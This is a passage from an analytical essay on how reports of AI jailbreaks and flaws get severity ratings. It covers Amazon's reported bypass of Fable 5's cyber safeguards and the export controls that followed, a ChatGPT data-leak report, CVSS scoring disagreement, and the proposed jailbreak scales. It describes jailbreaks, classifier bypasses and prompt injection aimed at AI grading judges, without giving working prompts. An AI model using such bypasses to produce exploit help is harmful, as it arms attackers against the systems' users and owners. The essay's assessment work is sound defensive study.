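An assessor could have done the second check that Friday afternoon. If Amazon had tested 20 flaws, testing each one five times on each of eight models would have required 800 runs. With 50 runs at once and ten minutes a run, that would have taken two hours and 40 minutes, slightly less than the time between the deadline and the letter. Anthropic had already compared Fable's output with GPT-5.5's when it published its statement that day, but with an assessor, someone other than Anthropic would have vouched for the result.

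The third check would have done the most to settle the argument. For example, the assessor might have collected 40 unpublished flaws, of which Mythos could exploit 30 and Opus 4.8 only five. Anthropic would be right that Amazon had unlocked only routine work if Fable with the bypass exploited six, but the officials would be right if it exploited 28, however harmless Amazon's own examples were. According to Moussouris, Amazon tried its requests on Mythos and Opus as well as Fable, so its data may already contain a small version of this comparison.

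The logs were also available, because Anthropic requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. The model had been public for three days when the order came, so the whole record should still have existed, and none of it would have reached the 30-day limit before 9 July. An assessor with access could have looked for accounts that used the bypass and passed any leads to the intelligence agencies. Finding no leads would have weakened the suspicion about the Chinese-linked group without disproving it, because attackers can disguise where they are.

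Someone also has to decide what to do while a flaw's severity is still disputed. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi thinks that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when the government asked, but also that there was no jailbreak. A developer can agree to a pause of a few days without accepting the other side's severity rating, and such a pause would have been far less disruptive than the 19 days that Fable was offline.

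A smaller measure might also have been enough. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Anthropic redirected certain risky prompts to a less advanced model as a stopgap. Redirecting every security-related request while an assessor ran the checks would have kept Fable available for everything else.

### The new classifier and the end of the controls

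On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.

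In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts would also be easier to spot. The 99% figure covers only the technique the classifier was built to stop, not variations on it.

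When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's retests are right, someone who repeats Amazon's work may now get much the same help from Opus 4.8. In that case, the repair would have reduced the danger only if the bypass could also have reached something more serious.

The repair also made the product worse for some users, because the classifier now flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but gives no figure. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been right about the harm to defenders, though wrong that the behaviour couldn't be blocked. She titled a later post *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

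CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree they are "extraordinarily strong". The newsletter Shopifreaks, citing a report in Wired, says the department cleared Fable after CAISI judged the safeguards robust enough. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its view counts against the need for the order. But Anthropic's summary of CAISI's private verdict on Anthropic's product is a poor substitute for the verdict itself, and safeguards can be strong overall while failing badly in one place.

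The safeguards and Anthropic's promises had changed by the time the controls were lifted, so their removal doesn't show who was right about severity in June. Officials could say that their order had worked, and Anthropic could say that officials had overreacted to a minor bypass. If CAISI published its results for the old safeguards, they would help to decide between these accounts.

The dispute is also the first clear example of the government action that a developer might hope to avoid by rating a report too low. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. If so, developers have a reason to act quickly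 on serious findings rather than keep them quiet. Anthropic responded by drafting a shared severity scale, CJS, with Amazon among its partners.

### A leak or an invented answer

The Fable dispute was about the severity of a reproducible result. A report about ChatGPT shows what can go wrong when the company can't reproduce a reported result.

Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, told OpenAI through Bugcrowd that ChatGPT had shown him another user's information during normal use. Uzonyi (2026) writes in *URGENT* that a reviewer closed the report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. A follow-up report was marked as a duplicate. After he filed again, OpenAI reopened the case, saying that a wider internal review had confirmed an underlying technical issue that occurred only in narrow conditions. It rated the report P1, the highest priority, paid him $2,000 and marked the flaw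 as fixed.

This is Uzonyi's own account. Bugcrowd's site lists the report as disclosed and shows the same priority, reward and status, but its text still includes a notice that OpenAI hadn't approved publication.

It also contradicts itself on the most important point, whether OpenAI confirmed that the data was authentic and belonged to somebody else. The abstract states that OpenAI did. A later passage states that OpenAI did not, and accepted only that he had seen unexpected output that appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to his conversation. The P1 rating suggests that OpenAI took the flaw seriously, but it doesn't prove that a real person's data leaked.

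The first reviewer had a hard task because an invented record can look just like a leaked one. Rerunning the prompt is the usual test, but it often misses rare faults. If a leak occurred once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer who tried 50 times would miss it about 95% of the time. A made-up answer wouldn't reappear either, so failing to reproduce the output barely helps tell the two apart.

Uzonyi recommends that a company check its own records before closing any report that contains specific, consistent personal data. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people report seeing someone else's data and ten of them are right. Nine of the ten real leaks contain convincing detail, but so do 495 of the 990 reports of invented data. Fewer than 2% of these 504 detailed reports are real. A reviewer who assumes that a detailed report contains invented data will therefore nearly always be correct, but will dismiss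 nine of the ten real leaks.

Checking the records for all 504 would take 252 hours at half an hour each, or 28 hours for each leak found. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a fault that shows customers' data to strangers, even if it would strain a team already overloaded with poor reports. A platform can't check the records itself, but it could require a client to confirm that someone has checked them before closing such a report as not reproducible.

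The duplicate label made the mistake harder to correct. A second report normally strengthens the first, but a reviewer who marks it as a duplicate of a closed report can close it without looking again. Uzonyi says the evidence stayed the same between the rejection and the P1 rating, and only the rigour of the review changed. He can't know what else OpenAI had learned by then, such as whether other users had reported the same flaw.

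The reward is also hard to interpret. If the report went through OpenAI's security bounty, $2,000 is 2% of the programme's maximum, which seems low for its top priority. OpenAI may have reduced the reward because the conditions were narrow, or because Uzonyi found the fault by accident and couldn't show how to trigger it.

### Known limits

Developers often answer reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections by saying that no model is immune, which is true as far as anyone knows. Anthropic warned when it released Fable that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. One official took Anthropic's warning as an admission and accused the company of having known that a jailbreak could occur. The Decoder replied that anyone who works closely with AI models knows this, and that what matters is how severe a breach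 is and how quickly the company responds.

The same argument applies when a developer closes a report because the weakness is well known. Every software company knows its code contains bugs, but that is no reason to reject a report of a particular one. A general limitation explains why a flaw exists, but not how much harm it does.

A numerical claim in a model card, of the kind that reporters tested at DEF CON, would separate accepted risks from new flaws. If a company states that hidden instructions on a web page take over its browsing agent in no more than 2% of attempts, two successes in 100 attempts would fall within the accepted risk. Eight would be good evidence against the claim, because a 2% rate would produce at least that many in only about one in 1,000 such tests. Without a stated number, the company can call either result a known limitation.

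Anthropic's statement on 12 June came close to this approach by distinguishing narrow jailbreaks, which it expected, from universal ones, which no tester had yet found. Its weakness was that Anthropic also decided which kind of jailbreak Amazon's was.

### No ruling at all

SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's chemical weapons report. His jailbreak sounds worse than Amazon's in breadth, because it was universal, and perhaps in subject matter. The comparison is uncertain because nobody assessed how accurate the model's instructions were or whether they went beyond public sources.

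The difference in treatment had little to do with either question. Amazon had already invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and its chief executive could raise a flaw with the White House during a call about another subject. Barton-Cooper had only an email address to write to. Amazon's report received an official judgment of severity within a day, while Barton-Cooper's never received one. No independent party judged the severity of either report.

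A reporter who gets no reply also has no decision to appeal. HackerOne's mediators take complaints about unanswered reports, but only for programmes that HackerOne hosts, and SpaceXAI had no jailbreak programme on any platform. A shared intake body could at least have recorded the date of the report, asked a chemist to read the instructions and asked SpaceXAI for a reply.

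## Whether separate judges agree on severity

An independent ruling on Amazon's report or Barton-Cooper's would have been of little use if a second competent judge would probably have disagreed. The best evidence on how often judges agree comes from ordinary software, where security staff have scored flaws with CVSS for nearly two decades.

### How a CVSS score is built

In CVSS version 3.1, the scorer makes eight choices about a flaw. Four cover where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, what access the attacker already needs, and whether a victim has to do something. Three cover the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, called Scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw. A fixed formula turns these choices into a score. A score from 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and anything above that is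 Critical.

Take a PDF file that gives an attacker full control of a computer when the victim opens it. A scorer who decides that the attack is local, because the flaw is in a program on the victim's own machine, gets:

- **Exploitability:** 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835
- **Impact:** 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873

These add up to 7.708, which CVSS rounds up to 7.8. Microsoft gave Follina, another malicious document, the same score. The 0.55 is the value for a local attack. A scorer who thinks the attack comes over the network, because the PDF arrived by email, uses 0.85 instead and gets 8.8. If she also decides the damage spreads to other parts of the system, the score becomes 9.6. The two scorers agree about what the attacker can do, but one rates the flaw High and the other Critical.

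### What happened when 196 people scored the same flaws

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each score four flaws from written descriptions. Participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, and half considered themselves advanced or expert. The researchers compared some of the participants' choices with CVSS's own guidance. The last column is calculated from the shares, and a coin toss would give 50%.

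| Flaw | Choice | What scorers chose | Correct answer | Chance that two scorers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF | Local or network attack | About 60% local | Local | 52% |
| Web page that attacks the Chrome browser | Local or network attack | About 70% network | Network | 58% |
| Malicious code in a link (reflected cross-site scripting) | Does a victim have to act? | 76% yes | Yes | 64% |
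| Malicious code stored on a website (stored cross-site scripting) | Does a victim have to act? | 58% yes | Yes | 51% |
| Both kinds of cross-site scripting | Does the damage spread? | About 60% no | Yes | 52% |
| Malicious PDF, Chrome flaw and a database attack | Does the damage spread? | About 60% no | No | 52% |

The judges agreed least about scope. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Agreement on scope was below 0.1 for every flaw, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

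Adding more judges wouldn't necessarily help, because a panel reduces random mistakes but is more likely than a single judge to make a mistake that most of its members share. About 60% of the scorers thought the damage from cross-site scripting didn't spread, which is wrong under the CVSS guidance. A panel of nine such people deciding by majority vote would get the answer wrong about 73% of the time.

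Wunder and colleagues chose flaws and metrics that experienced scorers had told them caused arguments, so these results probably overstate everyday disagreement. NIST and HackerOne agreed on about 80% of individual CVSS values, which may be closer to normal. But the study didn't test whether people agreed about how much damage a flaw does, because that depends heavily on context that a short description can't include.

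Earlier experiments also found large differences in scores. Wunder and colleagues report that Holm and Afridi had 384 people score flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database in a 2015 study, and that 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity band from the database's. Allodi and colleagues had 73 people score 30 flaws. Computer science students were the least accurate, but scores from security students and professionals also varied widely.

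#### The same person, nine months later

Wunder and colleagues then asked 59 of the participants to score two of the same flaws again after nine months. Of the 118 new ratings, 67 were in the same severity band as before, 27 were higher and 24 were lower, so 43% had changed. Of the 59 participants, 68% changed at least one of their two ratings.

If one person's ratings of the same flaw often move by a band, a one-band difference between a company and a reporter is hard to interpret. Microsoft's and Tenable's ratings of the Synapse caching flaw differed by one band, which is weak evidence of real disagreement. The three-band difference between their ratings of the 2022 flaw is harder to attribute to noise.

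The changes also raised severity ratings about as often as they lowered them. The test for biased grading described earlier, in which outside experts re-rate a sample of old reports, assumes that honest differences are similarly balanced. It would still work with inconsistent judges, but it would need more reports.

Inconsistent scoring also affects how an appeals body should work. In the follow-up, 23% of ratings rose just because somebody scored the flaw again. If an appeals body had the same error rate and could only raise ratings, nearly a quarter of the reporters who appealed against a fair rating would get a higher one by chance. Letting the body lower ratings too would remove most of that advantage, but it would also discourage some reporters with good cases from appealing.

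#### Why scorers disagree

People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better in the study, but people with more years of CVSS experience did not. About 30% of participants had never read the documents, and the guidance on difficult cases is spread over three documents, one of which contains 29 worked examples.

Some scorers chose a score first and then filled in the form to produce it. One participant thought a flaw deserved a low score, so he claimed that an attacker needed physical access to the machine, which he admitted was an arbitrary choice. An honest scorer might do this to correct a formula that gives a silly answer, but a company that wanted a low rating could do the same, and a reader couldn't tell the difference from the completed form.

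The participants also disagreed about what should get a score at all. Some websites reveal which version of their server software they run, which helps an attacker look for known flaws but does no damage alone. Under the CVSS rules, a weakness that does no damage scores zero, but only 9% of participants gave this one zero and most rated it Medium. Jailbreaks that work only on harmless requests raise a similar problem.

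### Two scales for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic drafted CJS after the Fable 5 dispute so that developers and governments could describe jailbreaks in the same terms. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

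Both scales cover only cyber misuse and add up points on four axes.

| | Anthropic's CJS | Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: what the attacker gets beyond existing tools | 0 to 4; the top score means expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 0 to 3; the top score means attack skills similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack it works for | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
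| Ease of use: how much work the attacker still has to do | Higher if the model does more of the work | 0 if an expert has to steer it; 3 if a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery: how easily an attacker can get the technique | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full marks if it is public | 0 if it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment; 3 if anyone can look it up |
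| If capability gain is zero | Scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, "Informational" | The other axes can't raise the rating |
| Result | Five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (Critical) | A rating from low to critical |

Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each level were five times as serious as the last, two judges who differed by two levels would disagree about a flaw's seriousness by a factor of 25.

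The person scoring a jailbreak on Anthropic's scale may raise the final level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output dangerous enough to need a response, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, or a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another. This prevents a developer from calculating a high score and then lowering it, but not from choosing low scores on the four axes, as the CVSS scorer who worked backwards did.

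The Forum separates its axes into severity (capability gain and breadth) and likelihood (the two kinds of ease). It also stresses that a zero means the platform's ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless. Anthropic's term for a zero, "informational", is less suitable because reporters already know it as the label on reports that earn nothing.

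Anthropic's way of scoring discovery would also cause problems in a paid bounty. A technique scores higher if its reporter posts it on X than if she keeps it secret. That makes sense for estimating how soon attackers will use the technique, but a bounty that paid according to the total score would pay discreet reporters less. Anthropic's cyber programme pays nothing, so the problem hasn't arisen there. A bounty could avoid it by leaving discovery out of the reward.

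Worked examples help most with extreme cases. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two from Anthropic's draft. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0. Few people would dispute either rating, so the flaw that Amazon reported is a better test of whether judges agree.

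### Scoring Amazon's finding twice

The table gives illustrative scores for Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 on the Forum's four axes. The first column assumes Anthropic was right that other public models could produce the same results. The second assumes the bypass also gave attackers a moderate amount of help that they couldn't get elsewhere.

| Axis | Other models do as well | Moderate gain | Reason for the score |
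|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 | The point in dispute |
| Breadth | Not counted | 1 | Finding flaws and writing code to exploit them are closely related tasks |
| Ease of use | Not counted | 1 | Moussouris describes people carrying out several manual steps |
| Ease of discovery | Not counted | 1 | A skilled team found it within days and didn't publish it |
| Total | 0 | 5 out of 12 | |

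A judge who preferred Anthropic's account, in which the model wrote a working exploit itself, might give 2 for ease of use. That would raise the total in the second column from 5 to 6 and make no difference in the first. Disagreement over the last three axes has no effect if the capability gain is zero.

The first column is CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. In the second, the scorer would add up all four axes, and nobody could later lower the resulting level.

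Outsiders can test that axis without knowing the bypass by giving other public models the code that Amazon asked Fable to examine. A developer could therefore release the code and keep the bypass secret.

Showing that another model can find the same flaw isn't enough. Suppose Fable finds it in 90% of attempts and an older model in 5%. Someone who ran the older model 60 times would have about a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and could truthfully report that both models found it. That may be a fair comparison if the task is to write an exploit, because an attacker can run each attempt automatically and see which works. If the task is to spot a flaw, the attacker may need an expert to sort the real finding from dozens of false alarms. Anthropic accounts for this by rating the capability gain lower when an expert has to choose between good and bad outputs. A fair comparison would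 therefore give each model's success rate and false alarms.

Running other models can show that the gain is close to zero, but deciding whether a real gain deserves a 1 or a 3 is harder. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a modified Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their differences and estimate again. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one scenario, and their confidence varied greatly. An independent panel would have to make similar estimates, often in less time.

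### When every developer points to another model

A jailbreak can add little to what attackers can already get if a rival's model has weak safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little under the Forum's framework, because attackers can already buy that service or use a model with fewer safeguards.

Severity ratings can become circular when they count only the help a jailbroken model gives beyond what other models provide. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and an attacker can jailbreak either one. Each company can rate its own jailbreak at zero because the other company's model gives the same help. Neither flaw is then rated as serious, although the attacker would lose the capability if both companies fixed their models.

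Safeguards differ enough between models for this to matter. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Gleave's FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against each of four models and found 448 universal jailbreaks in SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, and FAR.AI put the cost for the other two at more than $14,200. Anthropic could argue that, for any task Grok does as well as Fable, a jailbreak of Fable saves an attacker at most about $58.

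An assessor could prevent this by comparing a jailbroken model only with other models whose safeguards are working, or by scoring a technique that affects several models as a single flaw. The problem didn't arise in the Fable dispute, because GPT-5.5 found Amazon's vulnerabilities without anyone bypassing its safeguards.

0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, goes the other way and gives more points to a technique that works on more companies' models. The formula in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* is

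score = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*)

*BV* is the share of companies affected, *BM* the share of models affected, *RT* the share of harmful subjects the technique works on, and *FD* the average quality of the successful answers. In an example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a technique scores 6.95 if it affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers with an average quality of 80%. A technique that worked perfectly on every subject, but on only one model from one company, would score 6.65.

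Two judges would probably agree closely on a 0DIN score because they can count three of the four inputs. If they disagreed about the quality of the answers by 20 percentage points, the score would change by only 0.6. But the formula has no term for capability gain, which may matter more than the inputs that are easy to agree on. A technique that made every model recite a well-known recipe could score 10, while one that got a new weapon design out of a single model would score 6.65 at most.

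### Tests that a jailbreak either passes or fails

The private biology programmes fix their questions in advance, but they define a "universal" jailbreak differently. OpenAI requires a single prompt to get answers to all five questions. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it reliably produces answers that break its policy, regardless of what the user asks. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

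A technique that works on 80% of biology questions, with each question independent of the others, would meet FAR.AI's standard but would succeed on all five of OpenAI's questions only about 33% of the time. If success varied randomly from run to run, a participant who could try ten times would have about a 98% chance of succeeding on all five in a single run at least once. A pass/fail test therefore needs a rule on the number of attempts as well as a list of questions.

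A grader also has to decide whether each answer is detailed enough to count. Requiring every answer to pass magnifies differences between graders. If a lenient grader accepts 90% of borderline answers and a strict one accepts 70%, a set of five borderline answers has a 59% chance of passing with the lenient grader and a 17% chance with the strict one.

Before the round opens, a developer could limit this by listing the facts each answer must contain and giving a sealed copy to someone outside the company. The list could stay secret, but the developer couldn't raise the standard after seeing a successful attack. Two biologists could then mark each answer separately against the list, and a third could mark any answer they disagreed on.

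Outsiders also can't always repeat the test. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes how Anthropic invited researchers to attack safety classifiers it hadn't yet released. A participant who disputed a result in such a programme would have needed Anthropic's help to have an independent expert repeat the attack.

### AI models as graders

Grading jailbreaks by hand soon becomes impractical. Testing each of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks with 20 harmful requests would have given a person 30,000 answers to read per model.

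Scale AI's *Fortress* tests safeguards with more than 1,000 prompts written by experts. A panel of AI judges marks each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. Scale AI says these rubrics are more reliable than one general rubric or a keyword search. Each harmful prompt also has a harmless counterpart, so a model can't get a good overall result just by refusing everything.

A specific rubric should make AI judges more consistent, but consistent judges can still be wrong. In the software studies described earlier, GPT-5 failed to recognise most invalid reports, and Elastic's agent kept making mistakes after repeated corrections. Judging a biology answer is a different task, so these results show only that an AI grader's errors can be large and mostly in one direction.

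Even a much better grader would produce many false alarms if dangerous answers were rare. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 contain dangerous answers, and an AI judge classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 19 of the dangerous transcripts and 49 of the harmless ones, so only 28% of the flagged transcripts will be dangerous. The judge would still be useful as a first filter, because experts would read 68 transcripts instead of 1,000, but they would miss one dangerous answer.

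Random judging errors matter much less when a jailbreak has to work on many requests. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers would almost never flag 16 out of 20 by accident. But if a model invents a laboratory method that looks right, the judge may accept it every time.

Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote will be wrong about 3% of the time. If the same invented method fools all three, the vote will still be wrong 10% of the time. A dishonest reporter can also plant instructions to the judge in a transcript (prompt injection). Programmes that let AI judges decide rewards would need people to check a random sample of the judges' decisions, including rejections.

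### What a shared scale can fix

A shared, public scale would deal with the hidden and incompatible rubrics described earlier and let a developer and a reporter identify which axis they disagreed about.

According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum wants teams developing fixes to be able to rely on its ratings, but its report doesn't identify who would assign them. Developers could keep grading flaws in their own models, or an outside expert or clearinghouse could apply the same public scale.

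If developers do the grading, the choice between 0 and 1 for capability gain matters most, because a zero ends the scoring and the developer doesn't have to explain the other three axes. One remedy would be to require evidence for every zero, such as which models gave equally useful answers, how many times the developer ran each one and how often it succeeded. Anyone who doubted the rating could then repeat the test.

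Developers also have an interest in how the scale defines its terms. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will have the same credibility problem as scoring systems run by software vendors. It favors moving the scale to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards and is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale to OWASP would bring in more outsiders without removing the developers.

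Tom's Hardware found the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's, but couldn't confirm whether Anthropic had helped write it. Similar scales make ratings easier to compare, but they can also share mistakes, such as the circular baseline. The comment period gives outsiders a chance to correct that baseline.

Neither scale covers biological or chemical weapons, for which the rubrics remain private. The newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can control a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot, and Anthropic's four axes don't include what the model has access to. CVSS has a similar weakness. The newsletter cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, and says CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for US federal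 agencies.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) that setting and testing thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be difficult. It could find out how difficult before it finalises the new scale. For example, it could ask ten raters, half of them from outside the industry, to independently score 40 jailbreaks that developers have already fixed. The results would show which axes people interpret differently and whether developers' employees give lower scores than outsiders. Repeating the exercise a few months later would show how often raters change their own scores.

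CVSS illustrates the problem with leaving this until later. Its maintainers introduced the Scope metric in version 3.0 in 2015. By 2020, Allodi and colleagues had left Scope out of their experiment because even CVSS's designers struggled to identify its correct value. The maintainers didn't remove it until version 4.0 in 2023.
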